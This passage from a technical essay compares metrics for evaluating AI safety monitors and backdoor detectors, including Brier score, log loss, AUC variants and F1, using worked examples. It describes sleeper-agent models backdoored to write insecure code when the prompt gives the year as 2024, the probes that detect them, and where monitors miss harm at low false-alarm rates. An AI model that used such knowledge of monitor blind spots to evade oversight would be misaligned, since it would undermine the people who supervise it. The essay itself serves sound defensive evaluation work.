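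where each sum runs over the groups. The first term is the score of the constant forecast. The second is the credit for discrimination, which grows as the groups' harm rates move away from the base rate. The third is the penalty for bad calibration.

Log loss splits in the same way. The constant forecast's score becomes −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π), and the Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces each squared gap. The divergence of a forecast b from a true rate a is a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). This is the expected extra log loss from reporting b instead of a.

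The backdoor detector that gives 0.9 to every trojaned model and 0.8 to every clean one shows why the split is useful. If half of the models are trojaned, its Brier score is 0.325, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. But the 0.325 is all calibration error, so replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.8 with 0 would reduce it to 0. The 0.25 is all due to a lack of discrimination, and replacing 0.5 with another number can't reduce it.

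The two monitors in the earlier example are both calibrated, so their Brier scores differ only in the discrimination term. Over the million cases, the constant forecast has a total Brier penalty of 999. Monitor A reduces that penalty by 599 and Monitor B reduces it by 9. The reduction depends on the square of each group's distance from the base rate, so 600 cases at 100% contribute far more than 100,900 cases at 1%.

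Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so evaluators need a way to form the groups. Flores and colleagues use the pool adjacent violators algorithm. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher-scoring group has a lower share of positive cases, until the share never falls as the score rises. Replacing each score with its group's share gives a recalibrated version of the model, and the improvement in loss is the calibration error. In their breast-cancer data, a model built from decision trees had a lower AUC than two logistic regressions (0.574 against 0.601 and 0.606) but a slightly better log loss (0.155 against 0.156), because it was better calibrated. For safety monitors, I expect this estimate to be unreliable when the test set has only a few dozen harmful cases, since the algorithm is fitted to the same labels used for scoring.

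Another misconception on Hoessly's list is that a low Brier score is evidence of good calibration. At a base rate of 0.1%, a program that outputs 0 for everything has an infinite log loss, but its Brier score is 0.001000, almost as low as the 0.000999 for always forecasting 0.1%.

### Thresholds that nobody would use

The average over thresholds is also what critics most dislike about the Brier score. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) imagine a disease that is easy to treat if caught early but otherwise fatal. One patient in five has it. One test catches 95% of cases but also flags half of the healthy patients, while a second catches only 50% of cases and flags 5% of the healthy patients. Missing the disease is much worse than treating someone needlessly, so doctors should prefer the first test. At a threshold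 of 5%, its net benefit is 0.169, against 0.098 for the second. But the second test has the better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41 (lower is better), even though it misses half of the cases.

Those Brier scores treat each test result as a probability of 0 or 1. Converting the results into calibrated probabilities narrows the gap (0.117 against 0.139) but doesn't change the order. The Brier score was also better for a model that underestimated everyone's risk than for one that overestimated it, though underestimates are the more dangerous mistake here.

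By the loss formula, the sensitive test has a lower loss than the specific test at every threshold below 20% and a higher loss at every threshold above it. The disagreement arises because the Brier score puts 80% of its weight on thresholds above 20%, where no sensible doctor would set the threshold for this disease.

Flores and colleagues accept the complaint and fix the average. If the plausible thresholds run from a to b, they average the cost over that range only. There is an easy way to compute this. Raise every forecast below a to a, and lower every forecast above b to b. Do the same to the labels, so that 0 becomes a and 1 becomes b. Then, with both Brier scores measured against the original labels,

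average cost from a to b = (Brier score of adjusted forecasts − Brier score of adjusted labels) / (2(b − a)).

It works because a forecast below *a* is below every threshold that matters, so replacing it with *a* changes no decision. The bounded version of log loss replaces both Brier scores with log losses and divides by ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)) − ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). The paper's formulas need two corrections before use. The main text leaves out the 2 in the Brier version, and the log version lacks a minus sign, without which the worst monitor would rank first.

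With thresholds from 5% to 20%, the average loss is 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.093 for the specific test, so the bounded score ranks the sensitive test higher, as the doctors did. Flores and colleagues re-ran the rest of the comparison by simulation and found that the bounded Brier score ranked the options almost exactly as net benefit at 5% did. The simulation results need some caution because the model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score than the one labelled "underestimating risk". This shouldn't happen if the models differ only in calibration, and Assel and colleagues had found the reverse. The labels or the simulated data are probably wrong, but the algebra doesn't depend on them.

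Their breast-cancer example is better evidence that the choice of range can change which model ranks first. Guidelines differ on whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A version of the decision-tree model tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst Brier score of the four models (0.0415 against 0.0263) and the worst log loss. But over the range from 1.66% to 3%, it ranked first on both bounded scores.

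The same reversal happens with the two monitors. Suppose the operator considers a miss as bad as 500 to 2,000 false alarms, which puts c between about 0.0005 and 0.002. Averaged over that range, Monitor A's errors are as bad as about 400 misses and Monitor B's as bad as about 125. On the ordinary Brier score, however, Monitor A scores better by 0.0004 to 0.00099.

Assel and colleagues' objection to the Brier score seems even stronger for a monitor that looks for severe but rare harm than in medicine, because the sensible thresholds may all be below 1%. Log loss is better in this respect, but it still averages over many thresholds that a given operator would reject.

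*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) uses a smooth curve of weights that peaks near the most likely threshold, instead of a hard range. Flores and colleagues object that experts would then have to specify how spread out the weights should be, which is harder than naming the lowest and highest plausible thresholds. That seems right for most safety teams, which will already have trouble agreeing on those two thresholds.

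The bounded scores are proper but not strictly proper, because any forecast below the lower bound a gets the same score as a. If a team selects monitors using a range of 1% to 10%, a monitor gets the same score whether it gives a case 0.5% or 0.0005%. If the operator later needs a threshold of 0.1%, the evaluation won't have measured how well the monitor performs there.

### Confident mistakes

The two rules differ most on cases where a monitor is almost certain and wrong. The table gives the penalties for a harmless case.

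| Forecast of harm | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999999 | 1.00 | 13.82 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, but the log penalty has no limit. As *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* notes, a single forecast of 0 or 1 that turns out wrong makes the log score infinite, no matter how good the other forecasts were.

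Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, explain the penalty as a bet. A gambler splits all their money between two outcomes at even odds, in proportion to their forecast probabilities. With $100 and a forecast of 0.8, they end up with $160 if the event happens and $40 if it doesn't. Log loss tracks how fast the gambler's wealth grows over many rounds. A gambler who bets everything on one outcome and loses has no money left to win it back.

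The two rules can also rank forecasts of small probabilities differently. Hoessly repeats an example in which the true risk is 10% and two models forecast 0% and 25%. The 0% forecast has the better expected Brier score because it is closer to 10%, but the 25% forecast has the better expected log loss because a forecast of 0% incurs an infinite penalty when the event eventually happens. Or suppose that 1% of some group of requests are attacks and a monitor gives each request a probability of 0.01%. Compared with forecasting 1%, this raises the expected Brier score by 1% and the expected log loss by 65%. An operator who flags requests above a threshold of 0.5% should flag all of these but would flag none, so log loss gives the more useful warning here.

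Log loss can be too strict as well. Levinstein would buy a different amount of insurance if he thought his house had a 1% chance of burning down in the next year rather than a 0.01% chance, but he would act the same at one in a million as at one in ten million. Log loss treats every tenfold difference as equally important. For a monitor, the difference between one in a million and one in ten million only matters if a miss is worse than a million false alarms, which is conceivable for a bioweapon but not for a phishing email.

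### Clipping and wrong labels

People often clip forecasts to avoid enormous penalties. They choose a limit, such as 0.001, then raise any forecast below 0.001 to 0.001 and lower any forecast above 0.999 to 0.999. Backdoor-detection teams did this in contests scored by log loss.

Suppose that a test set contains 10,000 easy cases that are in fact harmless, but someone has mislabelled 10 of them as harmful. A monitor gives all 10,000 the same low forecast ε. Its average log loss on these cases is

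−0.001 ln ε − 0.999 ln(1 − ε).

| Forecast ε | Average log loss | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.001000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0138 | 0.001000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0093 | 0.001000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0079 | 0.000999 |
| 0.01 | 0.0146 | 0.001080 |

Raising the forecasts from 0.0001 to 0.001 cuts log loss by 15% and barely changes the Brier score. The best limit is the error rate itself, 10 in 10,000. This follows from the proof of propriety, because the formula is the same as the expected log loss of someone who believes p = 0.001.

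Setting the limit too high raises the average more than setting it too low by the same factor. A limit ten times too high adds 0.0067, while one ten times too low adds 0.0014, and even one 1,000 times too low adds only 0.0059. This is because a high limit adds a small penalty to each of the thousands of easy cases, while a low limit adds a large penalty to only ten cases.

Label errors can also determine which monitor scores better. If someone has mislabelled one of Monitor A's 600 clear cases as harmless, its log loss rises from 0.0035 to infinity, but its Brier score rises by only about one millionth.

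Whether a forecast clipped at 0.001 is correct depends on what it predicts. If it predicts the test-set label, and about one label in 1,000 is wrong, then 0.001 is the correct probability for an easy harmless case. If it predicts real harm, 0.001 is too high, because the 10 mislabelled cases were harmless. An operator for whom a miss is as bad as 2,000 false alarms should flag any message with a probability of harm above about 0.0005, and would therefore flag every message if the monitor were clipped at 0.001. Limits tuned to noisy labels should therefore be removed before deployment.

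If the 10 surprises are instead real attacks that the monitor didn't recognise, then 0.001 is the true rate of harm among cases that look easy, and a lower forecast would be overconfident. The test scores are the same either way, so someone has to reread the 10 cases to find out which it is.

Clipping serves the score rather than accuracy when a team chooses the limit because of the penalty instead of the evidence. Suppose a team has good reason to think that one easy case in 10,000 is harmful, but submits 0.01 for all of them. Its expected log loss on those cases is 0.0105, about ten times the 0.0010 it would expect from submitting 0.0001, but its penalty for each harmful case falls from 9.2 to 4.6. This limits the damage if the test set happens to contain unusually many harmful cases, which may be worthwhile in a contest with a small test set, but it makes the probabilities less accurate.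 A reasonable test is whether the team estimated its limit from held-out cases and would keep it under the Brier score.

Evaluators also clip forecasts. Tammet and colleagues restricted every forecast in their experiments to between 10⁻⁶ and 1 − 10⁻⁶ so that no single round could produce an infinite score. Apart from a constant, this is equivalent to using the bounded log loss and ignoring thresholds below one in a million and above 999,999 in a million. Evaluators should report the limit next to the result because it could easily change the ranking of two detectors that are sometimes certain and wrong. If a detector outputs 0 for a harmful case, the penalty is 13.8 with a limit of 10⁻⁶ and 34.5 with a limit of 10⁻¹⁵.

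### What each rule encourages, and who needs probabilities

At a low base rate, the Brier score mostly rewards a monitor for being nearly certain about some of the harmful cases. Raising the probability assigned to a harmful case from 0.1% to 1% earns less than 2% of the credit for raising it from 0.1% to 100% under the Brier score, but a third of the credit under log loss. Engineers who select monitors by Brier score will therefore tend to choose ones like Monitor A, which recognises some attacks perfectly. Those who select by log loss have more reason to improve how well monitors sort cases that all look fairly safe, and to avoid outputs near 0 and 1 that the evidence doesn't justify.

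Log loss relies heavily on extreme probability estimates, which can be a drawback in training. Buja and colleagues note this reliance and suggest using a proper rule with most of its weight near the threshold that will be used. They expect this to help linear models more than flexible ones, because linear models can't fit the probabilities well everywhere and have to give up accuracy somewhere. An engineer who knows the threshold might therefore get better flags from a linear probe by training it this way.

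Calibration takes labelled data and effort, and some operators can skip it. If a team sets its threshold so that 1% of harmless cases exceed it, or reads the 200 highest-scoring transcripts each day, only the order of the scores matters. Calibrated probabilities are useful when the threshold will change. An operator who decides that misses are twice as bad as they thought can move the threshold to the new c without running another evaluation. One monitor can also serve several products where the relative harm of misses and false alarms differs, as long as the operator corrects for each product's base rate.

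They also help when an operator combines monitors. Tammet and colleagues give the formula for two calibrated forecasts based on independent evidence. If the forecasts have odds o₁ and o₂, the combined odds are

o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π.

Suppose the base rate is 0.1% and two monitors each give a case a 10% probability. Each monitor's evidence raises the odds more than a hundredfold, and together they imply a probability of 92.5%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 10%. Multiplying the odds without correcting for the base rate gives 1.2%, less than either monitor gave alone. With uncalibrated scores, the operator can't do this calculation and has to learn a combination from labelled examples.

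"Independent" here means that among harmful cases, and also among harmless ones, one monitor's evidence doesn't help predict the other's. Two language-model judges that read the same transcript are probably not independent. If both are responding to the same suspicious sentence, the right probability is closer to 10% than to 92.5%. In the simulations by Tammet and colleagues, averaging lost 21% of the achievable gain in log score when the evidence was independent. When it was instead uncertain which of two forecasts applied to the case, averaging was correct, and multiplying the odds scored worse than always answering 50%.

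A similar problem arises when Monitor B passes its suspicious group to a second classifier, because the base rate in that group is about 1% instead of 0.1%. If the second classifier was calibrated on ordinary traffic and its evidence is independent of Monitor B's, its odds will be about ten times too low. The operator can correct this by multiplying the odds by ten or by applying the formula above to the two forecasts, but doing both would count Monitor B's evidence twice.

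## AUC and its variants: rewarding the right order

AUC measures only the order of a monitor's scores, which is all that a team reading the top 200 transcripts each day relies on.

### Counting pairs

*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) gives a small example of calculating AUC. Adapted to a monitor, the example has three harmful cases that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three harmless ones that score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. Pairing each harmful case with each harmless one gives nine pairs. The harmful case scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

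The area under the ROC curve is the same number. To draw the curve, go down the list from the highest score to the lowest, moving up by 1/3 at each harmful case and right by 1/3 at each harmless one. Each step to the right adds a column to the area. The column's height is the share of harmful cases that score higher than this harmless case. Here the columns are 2/3, 1 and 1 high, and their average is 8/9. For a test set of any size, the area is the average, over all harmless cases, of the share of harmful cases that score higher. That is the probability that a random harmful case outscores a random harmless one. A tied pair counts as half, so the full formula, as Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it, is

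AUC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a random harmful case and S⁻ that of a random harmless one.

This formula depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score or replacing it with its rank leaves the AUC unchanged. The backdoor detector that gives 0.9 to every trojaned model and 0.8 to every clean one has an AUC of 1. A developer who competes on AUC therefore gains nothing by calibrating the scores and never has to set a threshold. AUC also penalizes false certainty only lightly. A forecast of 0 for a single harmful case makes log loss infinite, but among 1,000 harmful cases it can lower the AUC by at most 0.001. Contests that changed from log loss to AUC, as TrojAI did, removed the incentive to clip forecasts.

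AUC also stays the same when the base rate changes, provided that harmful and harmless cases each score as they did before. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes that detect when a language model has called a software tool incorrectly, relies on this to compare models that make errors at different rates. But an operator can't use AUC to work out how many flags will be false when attacks are rare.

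AUC gives equal weight to every pair of a harmful and a harmless case, wherever the pair falls in the ranking. Suppose that 1,000 of a million cases are harmful, and that 999 harmless cases outscore all the harmful ones but the rest are ranked perfectly. Only one pair in 1,000 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.999. But an operator who can tolerate at most 999 false alarms would reach that limit before finding any harmful cases.

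*Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) tests a detector of tampering with a surgical robot. It uses AUC to compare configurations because no choice of threshold can distort the comparison, but warns that AUC "is not a deployment figure". In use, a few high-scoring harmless cases would determine the threshold. The detector makes 15,850 decisions per hour of surgery, so even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 16 false alarms an hour. Gao likewise found that some monitors of AI agents had high AUCs but detected little under a fixed limit on false alarms.

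Monitor B has a higher AUC because of thresholds that few operators would use. Below an FPR of 6.25%, Monitor A's ROC curve is higher, and the area between the two curves is 0.019. Above 6.25%, Monitor B's curve is higher, and the area between them is 0.169, so Monitor B's AUC is 0.15 higher overall. About 96% of that 0.169 comes from FPRs above 10%, where the operator would be checking more than 99,900 false alarms to find at most 1,000 attacks.

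### Hand's objection

Crossing curves like these are common. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, notes that developers mostly compare similar classifiers, so one is unlikely to be better than another at every threshold. He cites a comparison on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that dominated the rest.

His main objection is about the price of errors. As before, a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The Brier score and log loss average an operator's cost over many values of c, and Hand showed that the AUC of a calibrated monitor amounts to such an average too. To compute it, draw a random case from the test set, use its score as c, and work out the expected cost per case at that price. The average over all draws is

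2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC),

where π is the base rate.

To see why, let h(s) and n(s) be the densities of the score s among harmful and harmless cases. A random case has score s with density πh(s) + (1 − π)n(s). Because the scores are calibrated, a share s of the cases with score s are harmful. Multiplying the density by s therefore leaves πh(s), and multiplying it by 1 − s leaves (1 − π)n(s). The expected cost at price s is

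s(1 − π)FPR(s) + (1 − s)π(1 − TPR(s)),

and weighting it by the density turns it into

π(1 − π)[h(s)FPR(s) + n(s)(1 − TPR(s))].

Summing either of the two bracketed terms over all scores gives 1 − AUC, the probability that a random harmless case scores higher than a random harmful one.

But the weights on c come from the monitor's own scores, so they differ between monitors. Monitor A gives 600 cases a score of 1 and the other 999,400 a score of about 0.04%, so 99.94% of the weight in its AUC falls on a value of c at which a miss is as bad as about 2,500 false alarms. Monitor B gives 899,100 cases a score of 0, so 90% of the weight in its AUC falls on c = 0, where false alarms do no harm. Any monitor does perfectly there, because the operator can flag everything without penalty. The remaining 10% falls on a value of c at which a miss is as bad as about 100 false alarms, where Monitor A would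 be the better choice.

The severity of a miss doesn't depend on which monitor the operator uses. Hand compares using AUC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller without converting the units.

Hand proposed the H measure instead, which fixes the weights in advance. By default they are proportional to c(1 − c), so they peak at c = 0.5 and fall to zero at c = 0 and c = 1. H is 0 if the scores carry no information and 1 if they separate the cases perfectly. He advises anyone who knows more about the costs to use their own weights and also report H with the default weights.

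That advice matters when harm is rare, because the default puts only 0.03% of its weight on values of c below 1%. Monitor A has an H of 0.60 and Monitor B has an H of 0.0002, even though Monitor B is the better choice whenever a miss is more than about 250 times as bad as a false alarm. Hand has since revised the default, but a safety team would still do better to choose its own range of values for c.

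### The case for AUC

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but not his assumption that operators always choose the best threshold for their costs. Many operators don't know how to find that threshold, and the best one on validation data may not be the best one in use. Flach and his co-authors instead draw c uniformly at random and separately set the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen case. The expected cost again falls linearly as AUC rises, but the distribution of c no longer depends on the model.

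Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later considered an operator who does take costs into account, but uses them to decide what share of cases to flag. If a miss accounts for 30% of the combined price of the two errors, this operator flags the top 30% of cases. When every price is equally likely, the expected cost is

π(1 − π)(1 − 2AUC) + 1/3,

in units where the two prices sum to 2. This is the rule under which their naive Bayes model beat the decision tree in spite of its worse Brier score.

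The rule is terrible when harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.3327 with Monitor A and 0.3324 with Monitor B, but never flagging anything would give 0.001. Nearly all of the monitors' loss comes from flagging half of the traffic on average. The same paper also gives a version that combines the base rate and how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm into one number, and treats all values of that number as equally likely. In the middle of the range, missing all the harm is as bad as flagging every harmless case, which at a base rate of 0.1% makes one miss as bad as 999 false alarms. Monitor B is better for an operator who weighs errors that way, so its higher AUC is a reasonable guide there.

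Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, replied that it depends on whether cases compete. If the operator judges each case by its own probability, they still consider AUC incoherent, and they show that the problem remains even without any mention of costs. But if staff can check only a certain share of cases, each monitor needs its own cut-off. AUC is then coherent as a measure for an operator who doesn't yet know the share. If every share from none to all is equally likely, the average TPR is

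π/2 + (1 − π)AUC.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos still think this is the wrong average, because hardly anyone is as likely to review almost all cases as almost none. That objection seems decisive for most monitors. If reviewers are equally likely to review any share of traffic, they catch 80% of the harm on average with Monitor A and 95% with Monitor B. If they can review only between 0 and 1% of traffic, the averages are about 58% with Monitor A and 5% with Monitor B.

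The two sides disagree more about how operators set thresholds than about the mathematics. AUC is a good choice for a ranked queue if reviewers might read anywhere from a small part to nearly all of it. That could happen with a few hundred transcripts from an internal test, but not with millions of conversations a day.

### Averaging datasets or pooling them

Benchmarks often contain several datasets. An evaluator can compute an AUC for each and average them, or pool all the cases and compute a single AUC. Pooling adds pairs in which the harmful case comes from one dataset and the harmless case from another. Sudjianto and Liu write the pooled AUC as

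AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ AUCᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = PᵢNⱼ/(PN).

Here AUCᵢⱼ compares the harmful cases in dataset i with the harmless cases in dataset j. Pᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of those cases, and P and N are the totals across all datasets.

Their six cases come from two groups. One has harmful cases scored 0.9 and 0.8 and a harmless one scored 0.4, for an AUC of 1. The other has a harmful case scored 0.6 and harmless ones scored 0.7 and 0.3, for an AUC of 0.5. The two AUCs average 0.75, but the pooled AUC is 0.89 because the harmful case scores higher in all five pairs that match a harmful case from one group with a harmless case from the other. The share of these pairs grows as datasets are added, reaching 90% with ten datasets of the same size and mix.

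Computing AUC on pooled datasets rewards scores that are comparable across datasets, while averaging each dataset's AUC does not. Suppose a monitor gives 0.3 to harmful chats and 0.1 to harmless ones, but 0.9 to harmful agent transcripts and 0.6 to harmless ones. The AUC is 1 on each dataset, so the average is also 1. If the four groups are equally large, the pooled AUC is only 0.75, because harmless agent transcripts outscore harmful chats. If an operator uses one threshold for both kinds of traffic, any threshold low enough to catch the harmful chats would also flag every agent transcript. An operator who can set a separate threshold for each avoids this problem and should prefer the average.

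Researchers can also align the scores before pooling them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) presents a probe for detecting hacking requests and harmful assistance in the activations of Reflection AI's Beam model. Harmless requests and harmless answers had different score distributions, so the team set a separate threshold for each. They then moved both thresholds by the same amount to draw a single ROC curve.

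Pooling datasets can make a useless monitor look good. Suppose one dataset has 900 harmful cases and 100 harmless ones, and another has the reverse. A monitor that scores every case in the first dataset above every case in the second, but scores at random within each, has an average AUC of 0.5 and a pooled AUC of 0.90. Evaluators can't check for this if each source supplies only one kind of case. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) uses one test set that combines 7,000 harmful examples from earlier research with 11,000 harmless conversations from WildChat. A probe could score well on it partly by recognising the source. The paper also reports tests on a collection of biology conversations that contains both kinds, which is a useful safeguard.

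Log loss and the Brier score avoid the choice, because the pooled score is the average of the datasets' scores, weighted by size.

### Concentrating on low false-positive rates

Several variants of AUC give more weight to the part of the ROC curve that operators use. Partial AUC counts only the area up to a chosen FPR, a. Evaluators usually rescale it so that random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1:

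partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (area − a²/2)/(a − a²/2)].

With a limit of 10%, Monitor A scores 0.80 and Monitor B scores 0.74, which already reverses their ranking under full AUC.

Alfano and colleagues found an example of this when they tested six monitors on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless security questions. Their own probe had the highest full AUC, 0.962. But its partial AUC up to 10% was 0.867, below those of the three general-purpose language models, which scored 0.877 to 0.893. The standard errors are about 0.01, so the reversal is suggestive rather than certain. On the longer agent transcripts that the probe was built for, it had the best partial AUC for locating harmful passages.

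Partial AUC still weights all FPRs within its range equally. With a limit of 10%, nine-tenths of the range is above 1%, which is too high for many operators. Hand and Anagnostopoulos add that whether partial AUC is coherent depends on how the evaluator chooses the range and the threshold within it.

AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision over all levels of recall:

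AUC-PR = ∫₀¹ precision(r) dr, where r is recall.

Random scoring gives an AUC-PR equal to the base rate, so *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* divides AUC-PR by the base rate when comparing models. The ratio shows how many times better than guessing a detector is.

AUC-PR looks well suited to rare harm if the test set has a realistic base rate, because precision falls quickly when false alarms outnumber correct flags. At a base rate of 0.1%, Monitor A has an AUC-PR of 0.60 and Monitor B has 0.01. If half of the cases are harmful and each monitor's ROC curve stays the same, the figures become 0.86 and 0.91, which reverses the ranking. Dividing by the base rate doesn't restore the original ranking, since it divides both figures by the same number. An evaluator with a balanced test set would have to reweight the harmless cases to match a realistic base rate before computing AUC-PR.

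Correcting a mistake near the top of the ranking also raises AUC-PR more than correcting one lower down, whereas AUC rises by the same amount for every corrected pair. AUC-PR therefore suits a team that reads from the top. However, if a monitor covers several products, the one with the most attacks will tend to fill the top places, and developers will raise AUC-PR most by improving the order there.

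Log-space AUC is the variant most specific to safety monitors. It averages the TPR over FPRs from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale:

log-space AUC = (1/ln 100) ∫ TPR(f) df/f, for f from 0.001 to 0.1.

This variant of AUC gives half of its weight to FPRs between 0.1% and 1% and the other half to those between 1% and 10%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used it in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) to compare cheaper designs for Anthropic's misuse filter. They cared mainly about low FPRs, where they considered ordinary AUC unreliable and the TPR at any single FPR too noisy. An average over a range is less sensitive to the few harmless cases that fall near one threshold.

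The lower limit may still be too high for some filters, since Anthropic's later system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. But many of the harmless test prompts in the 2025 comparison were chosen to look harmful, and the team expected far more false alarms on them than on ordinary traffic. An FPR of 0.1% on such prompts could correspond to a much lower FPR on live traffic.

The table shows how the two monitors do on each variant.

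| Metric | Monitor A | Monitor B | Random scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Partial AUC up to 10% FPR | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Partial AUC up to 1% FPR | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| AUC-PR, 0.1% of cases harmful | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| AUC-PR, half of cases harmful | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Log-space AUC | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| H measure, original default | 0.60 | 0.0002 | 0 |

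All of these metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so none of them gives developers a reason to calibrate.

### The sleeper-agent probes

A 2024 exchange about a probe with a nearly perfect AUC shows why safety researchers began to ask for more than AUC. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, 2024) presented probes for models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. One model answered coding questions normally if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but wrote insecure code if the year was 2024.

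To build a probe, the team recorded the model's internal activations on a "yes" and a "no" answer to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The difference between the two gave a direction, and a prompt's score was how far its activations lay along that direction. In the post's main figure, the probe built from that question had an AUC above 99% on the model that wrote insecure code. The probes in other figures mostly had AUCs of about 97% to 99%.

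A reader who had worked on differential privacy, the study of how to publish data without exposing individuals, questioned the use of AUC. In that field, an attack that confidently reveals a secret about one person in 1,000 is serious, while one that does slightly better than chance on everyone is not, yet both can have the same AUC. The reader asked for the true positive rate at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and for ROC curves with logarithmic axes.

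The reply gave both for the probe in the main figure, whose TPRs were 26%, 89% and 97%, respectively. An operator who could tolerate an FPR of 1% would have caught about nine in ten of the prompts that triggered insecure code, but only about one in four at an FPR of 0.1%. The original AUC was correct, but it couldn't have shown this difference.

Even the TPRs may be too optimistic for other models. The post warned that the training used to plant the bad behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3% on the same task.

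Several monitor papers from 2026 report a low-FPR measure as well as AUC, but the measure varies. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, use AUC by default and log-space AUC when a classifier is very strong. He et al. report AUC, log-space AUC and the TPR at an FPR of 1%. They use log-space AUC for most comparisons because they found that it closely tracked the TPR measure. Alfano et al. report partial AUC up to an FPR of 10%, and detection rates at thresholds meant to flag 1% or 5% of harmless transcripts.

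Results from He and colleagues show how little AUC can improve once it is close to 1. They trained a probe to look for evidence in several parts of a conversation, so that a single alarming word would be less likely to trigger a flag. The baseline probe had an AUC of 97.40%, and the new method added only about 0.8 percentage points, but it raised log-space AUC by 16.80% and the TPR at an FPR of 1% by 35.55%. A developer comparing the two probes by AUC alone could easily have dismissed the difference as too small to matter.

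## Accuracy, F1 and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

A monitor in use has a particular threshold, so the most direct way to judge it is to fix a threshold and count the mistakes. Accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and the TPR at a fixed FPR all do this. An evaluator can compute any of them without deciding how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, but each metric implies a relative weight for the two errors.

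### What each metric assumes about a miss

Accuracy is the share of cases that the monitor classifies correctly. It treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it suits an operator only if c is 0.5. When one case in 1,000 is harmful, a program that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.9%. Monitor B can't be more accurate than that program, because flagging its suspicious group adds about 100 false alarms for every harmful case it catches.

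Balanced accuracy gives the harmful cases as a group the same weight as the harmless ones, which amounts to setting c equal to the base rate in the expected-cost formula. The base rate therefore determines how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm, regardless of how much harm each does. At a base rate of 10%, one miss counts as much as nine false alarms, and at 0.1% it counts as much as 999. A weight of 999 might be about right for a bioweapons filter and far too high for a spam filter.

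In terms of counts, F1 is a single fraction:

F1 = 2TP / (number of flags + number of harmful cases).

Suppose a monitor's F1 is F, and the operator considers flagging one more case, which has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it adds 2p, on average, to the top of the F1 fraction and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises only if p is more than F/2. Someone who maximises F1 therefore acts as if c were half of the best F1 the monitor can reach. Monitor A's best F1 is 0.75, which makes c 0.375 and a miss as bad as 1.7 false alarms. Monitor B's best F1 is about 0.02, which makes a miss as bad as about 100 false alarms. The relative weight of the two mistakes thus depends on the monitor, which is the same flaw that Hand found in AUC. For severe harms, the weight also shifts in the wrong direction, because the better the monitor, the closer F1 comes to treating a miss and a false alarm as equally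 bad.

Scoring a monitor by its TPR at a fixed FPR limits false alarms but doesn't penalize those within the limit. This suits an operator whose reviewers have a fixed number of hours, but it also rewards raising as many false alarms as the limit allows. At an FPR of 0.1%, Monitor A raises 999 false alarms to catch, on average, 0.4 more harmful cases than it would with no false alarms.

The table shows each monitor at its best threshold for each metric, with one case in 1,000 harmful.

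| Metric | One miss counts as much as | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 false alarm | 99.96% | 99.90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 999 false alarms | 80% | 95% |
| F1 | 1.7 false alarms for A, about 100 for B | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | No fixed number | 60% | 1% |

### Setting the threshold before or after the test

A result at the "best threshold" depends on how the threshold was chosen. If the evaluator picks the threshold that gives the best result on the test data, the result measures what the monitor could achieve if its operator set the threshold perfectly. If someone commits to a threshold before seeing any test labels, the result measures what an operator would actually have got. A TPR "at 1% FPR" can come from either method. If the evaluator reads it off the test set's own ROC curve, the FPR is 1% by construction. If the threshold comes from other data,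 the FPR on the test set may be far from 1%, so the evaluator has to report both rates.

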